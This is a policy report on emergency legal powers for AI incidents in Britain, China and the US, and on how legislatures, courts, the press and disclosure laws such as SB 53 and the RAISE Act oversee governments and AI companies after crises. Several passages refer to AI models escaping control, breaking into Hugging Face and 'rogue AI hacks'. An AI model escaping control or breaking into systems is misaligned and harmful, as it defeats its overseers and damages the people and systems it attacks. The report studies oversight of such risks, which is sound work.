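Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, could cover an AI failure. It applies to events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including through disruption of communications, energy or health services. Ministers can then make regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament, including bans on travel and public gatherings. They must show that the need is urgent and that ordinary law may not be enough.

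The regulations expire after 30 days, or within seven days of going to Parliament if both houses don't approve them. They can't ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act. These limits are stricter than those in the American emergency laws. But ministers can make new regulations when the old ones expire, and a government with a loyal majority could keep doing so.

In a 2024 report, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the government lacked a central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents and proposed a reporting system. Such a system would help ministers decide whether they needed to use the 2004 act.

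China went further in February 2025, when its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention." Zhang and colleagues describe guidelines, issued that September, that divide AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and set out measures for the prevention, monitoring, response and recovery phases.

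The Chinese guidelines recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. This could reveal a cyberattack early. But China also requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so companies could use the same monitoring to detect political requests as well as dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues note that China's current measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They want developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures for each level of danger. This would put more of the burden on companies and need not involve monitoring users.

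### How the powers compare

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I (US) | National defence needs | President | No fixed limit on an order, but the law needs renewal | Courts | Companies |
| National Emergencies Act with IEEPA (US) | Unusual threat, largely from abroad | President | One year, renewable by the president | Courts; Congress can vote to end it, subject to veto | Companies and individuals |
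| State disaster laws (US) | Disaster, often including man-made events | Governor | Varies by state | Courts, and the legislature in many states | Everyone in the state |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US, proposed) | One of four kinds of AI incident | Homeland Security Secretary | No end date | Secretary, then an appeals court | Companies, and users through their accounts |
| California report (proposed) | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control | State officials | Until the imminent danger passes | Courts | AI developers |
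| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | Threat of serious damage | Ministers | 30 days, but ministers can make new regulations | Parliament and courts | Everyone |
| National plan and AI guidelines (China) | AI security incident | Authorities and AI companies | Four phases, through recovery | Companies assess their own response | Companies, and users through monitoring |

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter way to end emergencies in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorism. The executive could act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. Further two-month extensions would need majorities of 60%, then 70%, then 80%. Ackerman would also give the opposition control of the committees that oversee the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a majority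 can approve the first extension but later ones need 60%.

Under America's National Emergencies Act, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to continue, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep it in force. Under Ackerman's rule, by contrast, little more than a fifth of legislators could end it after six months. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in January, enough for the first extension of an AI emergency under that rule, but they would need Republican votes for the second.

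France's first extension of its state of emergency in 2015 passed by 551 votes to 6, enough to meet the rule's threshold at any stage. Hungary's 2020 emergency law passed by 137 to 53, or 72% of the votes cast, which would have fallen short at the 80% stage, after about six months. However, rising majorities offer little protection where changing the constitution is easier than renewing the emergency. Orbán's two-thirds majority could amend the constitution, so it could have abolished the rule first.

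A persistent danger also creates a problem for Ackerman's rule, because a small minority could end an emergency while copies of a dangerous model were still spreading. He would leave long-term problems to ordinary legislation, which seems right for inspections and shutdown orders, since a legislature can write those into law within six months. His design also requires an actual attack before the emergency begins, so a government could not use emergency powers when warned that a model was about to escape.

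The Cato Institute wants limits on what can trigger emergency powers, how long they last and what they cover, and it wants legislatures to approve them. It says that public anxiety or a company's internal warning should not be enough to declare an emergency, and that a technical body independent of the company involved could make the necessary findings. It also wants each renewal to require new evidence and a new vote, and wants legislatures to exclude the most extreme powers, such as commandeering property or suspending laws unrelated to the incident.

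None of the American laws or proposals in the table clearly meets all four criteria. California comes closest on evidence because it uses independent testers, but it relies on judges rather than a vote. The federal shutdown bill is fairly narrow in scope, except on user accounts, but it requires no independent finding or vote and has no end date. Britain's act is strong on approval and duration but weak on scope, because it was written to cover almost any disaster. A good AI law could combine Britain's deadlines with California's independent testing and a list of permitted orders.

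### Whether to write the powers in advance

Supporters of advance legislation can point to the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter, in which officials without a statute for unsafe AI models stretched an export law instead. With a prepared law, officials would at least know what they had to prove, and a judge would know what to check. Earlier research that Bjørnskov and Voigt cite also suggests that constitutional emergency provisions restrained democratic governments after terrorist attacks.

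Opponents reply that writing a power into law encourages governments to use it. When the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills in 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the constitution's framers may have suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." Rooney's research on international conflicts offers some support for this suspicion. The law professor David Cole objected to Ackerman's design partly because it would give legal approval to detaining people without individual suspicion. A shutdown law could similarly accustom officials and the public to the idea that the government may switch off a widely used information service.

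Both sides have a point, but they often mean different powers. An order to stop one model is easy to define and reverse, so legislating for it in advance is less risky than leaving officials to improvise. The argument for advance legislation is much weaker for standby powers over assemblies, internet access or everyone's computers, because those powers affect far more people than the model's developer and officials could use them for many other purposes.

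A narrow law also does little to prevent improvisation if officials can still use broader ones. The shutdown bill doesn't stop the Commerce Department from sending another export-control letter, so an official who found the bill's appeal process inconvenient could use that older power instead. Legislators could address this by making the bill's procedure the only lawful way to shut down an AI model, except in war.

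The steel case suggests that such a clause could matter. Several justices stressed that Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes, which made Truman's claim to an unwritten power much weaker. But the government can ignore an exclusive procedure in secret. A 1978 law generally required court supervision of national-security wiretaps inside the United States. After September 11 the Bush administration wiretapped some Americans' international calls without the court's approval, and the public found out only when the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005.

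## How oversight institutions fare after a crisis

A legal limit on emergency power, like the wiretap law that the Bush administration bypassed, does little unless someone outside the executive can find out when officials break it. This is the job of oversight institutions, meaning the legislatures, courts, auditors, regulators, independent evaluators and press that can check a government or an AI company. They often lose influence in the first weeks of a crisis, and how soon they regain it depends largely on how much information they can get.

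### Parliaments and courts during Covid-19

Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020), in *The Bound Executive*, surveyed more than 100 countries to test Schmitt's view that law can't constrain an executive in an emergency. They recorded the legal basis of each government's response to COVID-19, whether courts or legislatures oversaw it, and whether regional governments resisted it. They concluded that checks and balances had mostly kept working. Their *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive* describes how courts made governments follow the proper procedure for an emergency, weighed restrictions on rights against public health, ordered some governments to do more against the virus, and supervised decisions to postpone elections.

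In the survey examples given by Arnhart (2020) in *Emergency Powers During the Pandemic*, Kosovo's Constitutional Court ruled that a lockdown by decree needed the legislature's approval, and Israel's Supreme Court ruled the same about using phone data to track infected people. At least ten governments, all authoritarian, acted with no clear legal basis. Arnhart takes this as a defeat for Schmitt, but a victory in court can be modest. A few months after the Israeli ruling, parliament passed a law that allowed the tracking.

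Many legislatures cut back their work during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD, 2022) found that only about half of legislatures sat regularly between 1 March and 1 June 2020, while about a third sat irregularly and just over a tenth hardly sat at all. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19, a research project on legal responses to the pandemic, found that 20 of 49 legislatures had closed or suspended their work. Plenary debate declined in 57% of countries and committee work in 61%.

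These findings are compatible with Ginsburg and Versteeg's, because a legislature can pass an emergency law in one day and then go three months without asking how ministers are using it. Denmark's parliament had about 12 hours to review changes to its epidemic law. Committees, which do much of the detailed questioning, were disrupted at least as much as full debates.

*Should I Stay (Open) or Should I Close?*, a study of 159 countries, found no relation between the severity of Covid-19 and the limits on a legislature's work. It raises the possibility that governments used the health risk as an excuse to silence legislatures. Another explanation is that many legislatures closed in March 2020, before anyone knew how badly their country would suffer. A legislature's earlier strength was also a poor guide to what it did in the pandemic. WFD chose Brazil, Nepal and Ukraine for closer study because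 their legislatures had been about equally effective beforehand but played very different roles once it began.

Ginsburg and Versteeg don't expect every emergency to go as well as the pandemic. They argue that Schmitt's followers generalised from wars and other security crises, in which the executive has most of the information. In a pandemic the information is spread among many hospitals and towns, events move slowly, and the national government needs local officials to carry out its policy.

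An AI failure would probably have few of these features. A model could spread within hours, most of the evidence would be in one company's logs, and a president could deal with that company without the help of governors. An AI crisis could therefore leave courts and legislatures weaker than Covid-19 did, even if nobody intended it. A faulty medical model that harmed patients in hundreds of hospitals over several months would be an exception, because doctors and relatives at each hospital would have their own evidence.

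### How long corrections take

In the United States, legislatures took back more power from governors after Covid-19 than courts did. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) counts sixteen states, with about 43% of the country's population, in which governors lost emergency powers. People filed around 1,000 lawsuits against the pandemic measures, but only one, in Michigan, permanently removed a power, and the judges in that case split 4 to 3 along party lines. In the other fifteen states, the change came through the legislature. Lawmakers across the country introduced more than 750 bills on the subject in 2020 and 2021.

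Kentucky's legislature limited emergencies to 30 days unless it extended them, and required the attorney general's approval before a governor could suspend a statute. The legislature overrode the governor's vetoes of these laws, and the governor sued, but the state's highest court let them take effect. Ohio set a limit of 90 days. Pennsylvania voters approved the 21-day limit by about 52% to 48%, and the legislature soon used its new authority to end the Covid-19 emergency.

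Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks the states overcorrected. A part-time legislature might not reconvene in time to extend an emergency after a tornado, and a gerrymandered one might block a governor whom most voters support. Schwab prefers emergency sessions that begin automatically, fuller reports from governors, and legislative review of individual orders. Automatic sessions seem worth having in any case, because a legislature can't check the governor when it isn't in session.

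Party rivalry is a more serious worry. Most of these fights were between Republican legislatures and Democratic governors, so the same legislatures might not have challenged a governor of their own party. Ohio is an encouraging exception, since its Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto.

The corrections of the 1970s took much longer because the abuses were secret. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, which interviewed about 800 witnesses and examined some 110,000 documents in 1975 and 1976. It found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters. The FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups and had sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. These practices had continued under presidents of both parties.

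Congress then created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 it passed the wiretap law and set up a special court to apply it. The reformers had unusual advantages. Watergate had just forced a president to resign, the opposition held large majorities in Congress, and the agencies had kept written records of what they did.

The new court met in secret and normally heard only the government's lawyers. From 2006 its judges repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which had begun in 2001 without court approval. *USA Today* described such a programme in 2006 but had no documents to prove it, and little changed. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that anyone had monitored them. A month later the director of national intelligence told a Senate committee that the National Security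 Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for a National Security Agency contractor, gave journalists a court order showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal privacy board with access to classified files found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection, let outside lawyers argue before the secret surveillance court in important cases, and required the government to publish significant rulings. Some of this progress proved fragile. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the privacy board, leaving it without a quorum.

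| Power | Began | Proof became public | Main correction | Time from start | Time from proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and CIA spying on Americans | 1950s | 1971–75 | Surveillance law, 1978 | Over 20 years | 3 to 7 years |
| Bulk collection of phone records | 2001 | 2013 | Surveillance reform, 2015 | Nearly 14 years | 2 years |
| Michigan's pandemic orders | March 2020 | At once | Court ruling, October 2020 | 7 months | 7 months |
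| Ohio's pandemic orders | March 2020 | At once | Veto override, March 2021 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Pennsylvania's pandemic orders | March 2020 | At once | Referendum, May 2021 | 14 months | 14 months |
| Kentucky's pandemic orders | March 2020 | At once | Court let new laws take effect, August 2021 | 17 months | 17 months |

The difference between the last two columns is large. Once people had proof, reform took between seven months and seven years, while secrecy added more than a decade in both surveillance cases. Six American cases can't establish a rule, and an intelligence agency is harder to restrain than a governor, but the same contrast would probably apply to AI. Millions of users would notice an order to switch off a popular model and could complain the same day, but few of them would notice if the government had obtained their conversations with it.

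### What saved five democracies

Exposure also helped in more dangerous cases. In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell study executive aggrandizement, which is democratic backsliding led by an elected head of government. They cite earlier research that democracy survived fewer than a quarter of backsliding episodes between 1900 and 2019. To find out why some democracies survive, they matched five that did with similar ones that broke down.

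| Democracy that survived | How the leader lost power | Similar democracy that broke down |
|---|---|---|
| India under Indira Gandhi | She called an election and lost | Sri Lanka |
| Bulgaria | Boyko Borisov left office after corruption scandals and protests | India, 2000–2017 |
| Ecuador | Rafael Correa agreed not to run again, and his successor reversed his policies | Turkey |
| South Korea | Parliament impeached Park Geun-hye and a court convicted her | Hungary |
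| Slovenia | Janez Janša never had a majority of his own and lost an election | Hungary |

All nine governments began by pressuring the media and civil society, and most also weakened the courts. They differed in how well their leaders handled trouble. Williamson and colleagues conclude that democratic survival "may often happen by mistake." In the five countries where democracy survived, leaders mismanaged the economy or became involved in corruption, journalists exposed it, and large protests followed. The leaders then overestimated their popularity and underestimated the institutions that could still stop them. Where democracy broke down, leaders mostly avoided such a crisis or blamed it on others, often an ethnic or religious minority.

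Oversight institutions still matter. Park's corruption would have had no consequences for her if reporters had not revealed it or if she had controlled the judges. Her case suggests that holding a leader to account takes both a scandal and at least one institution that the leader hasn't captured. Removing the leader is not always enough. Voters in Bulgaria and Slovenia later returned Borisov and Janša to office, and in Sri Lanka the next government did more damage than the one it replaced.

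Williamson and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because they rest on nine cases. Hindsight is also a problem, since a leader who loses power will always seem to have miscalculated. Hungary counts as a breakdown in their data, but Orbán lost an election in 2026. Still, if they are right about blame, an AI failure with an unclear cause could help a leader in trouble. The leader could choose whom to blame for a frightening event, and journalists would find the failure much harder to investigate than a bribe.

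### Why AI is harder to oversee

The Church Committee could find out what had happened from the government's own files. After an AI failure, a legislature would have to subpoena a company for the model, its instructions and the record of what the model did. Legislators would need to know what to ask for and find somebody able to interpret the material. The company might hesitate to contradict the president in public, since Anthropic's treatment in 2026 gave every AI developer a reason to fear losing contracts or export permission.

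Models that a company uses only internally are harder still to oversee. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first and never release some of them. Academics, journalists and rival firms can test only the models they have access to. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and outsiders learned of its role because OpenAI told them.

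Stix and colleagues worry that an AI model used inside the company that built it could escape control, and that a company could gain enough hidden power from its models to disrupt democratic institutions. They reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use. They recommend that each company create a board to oversee internal use and share safety information with selected staff and government agencies. They also suggest that a company might offer the government this information in return for energy and better security.

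That exchange would probably make the models safer, but it would do little to restrain the government. Officials would learn about capabilities unknown to legislators and judges, and the company would depend on those officials for its electricity. If the officials and the company both wanted to hide a failure, nobody else would be able to object.

### Whether the remedies check the government too

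California and New York have gone furthest towards making AI companies report what happens inside them, California through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York through the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
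| Shorter deadline for the most urgent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Incident reports can arrive too late to correct a false official account. For example, California allows 15 days for most reports, according to National Law Review. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state's law, SB 53, did not cover the OpenAI break-in at all. This is probably because the law requires a report of a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Legislators narrowed the requirement in this way before passing the bill and also lowered the maximum fine, which had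 been $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The same analysis shows that an earlier version would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of internal models. Companies now send confidential summaries to the emergency office instead. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office must limit access to people with a specific need to know. From 2027 it will publish an annual report on incidents, but Johnson (2025) notes that the report will not identify the models involved. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers, but everyone else has to trust the one part of the executive that knows what happened.

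These laws do provide one check on the federal government, possibly by accident. If a president blamed an AI failure on protesters, a state office in California or New York might hold a report that contradicted him, and he could not order the governor to destroy it. Ginsburg and Versteeg found that regional governments played a similar role during the pandemic. This check would disappear if Congress replaced state rules with weaker federal ones, as the Trump administration wants.

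The definition of catastrophic risk in New York's RAISE Act excludes lawful federal activity, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The exclusion makes sense because a state could hardly regulate the armed forces. But a president who used AI to monitor opponents under an emergency order would call the order lawful, and a court might take years to decide whether it was.

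In *When the Guardrails Come Off*, Ryan (2026) draws on three decades of work in fragile states to argue that disclosure laws are only as durable as the institutions that receive the information. That seems right. As a simple improvement, a law could require the emergency office to send each serious report to the governor and to legislators from both parties at the same time.

**Whistleblower protection** could work where the company and the government both prefer silence. California's SB 53 lets protected employees sue if their employer retaliates. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and one of them removed contractors. This is a large gap, since Snowden was a contractor. The law protects people who report dangers from their employer's models, so somebody who revealed that officials had lied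 about an incident, especially with classified evidence, would need protection under federal law.

Independent evaluators can reduce the government's dependence on a company's own account. Illinois will require independent safety audits from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York has launched a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced systems and help the state review companies' safety plans. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. All of these bodies examine companies, and none is responsible for investigating whether a government has used AI illegally.

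Ryan proposes a body of experts with security clearances, independent of the Pentagon, that would check whether the limits in the Pentagon's AI contracts work in classified systems. Companies with government contracts would also have to publish which safeguards they had kept and which they had waived. Such a body could have tested both sides' claims in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The fate of the federal privacy board shows that the new body's independence would need protection, for example through fixed terms and a rule that a president can dismiss members only for misconduct.

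**Technical staff for legislatures** would help with every other remedy, because legislators can make little use of reports they can't judge. Congress once had such staff in its Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the 1970s under a board split equally between the parties. In 1984 the office published a sceptical study of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the study, but the office asked outside experts to review it and stood by it. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 to save about $20 million a year.

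A similar office for AI could question both a company's and the White House's explanations of an incident. Unlike a federal agency or a company's auditor, it would answer to the opposition as well as the majority. To be useful in a crisis, it would need security clearances and a legal right to see the company's logs and test results. Otherwise its experts would have to rely on whatever the company and the president chose to release.
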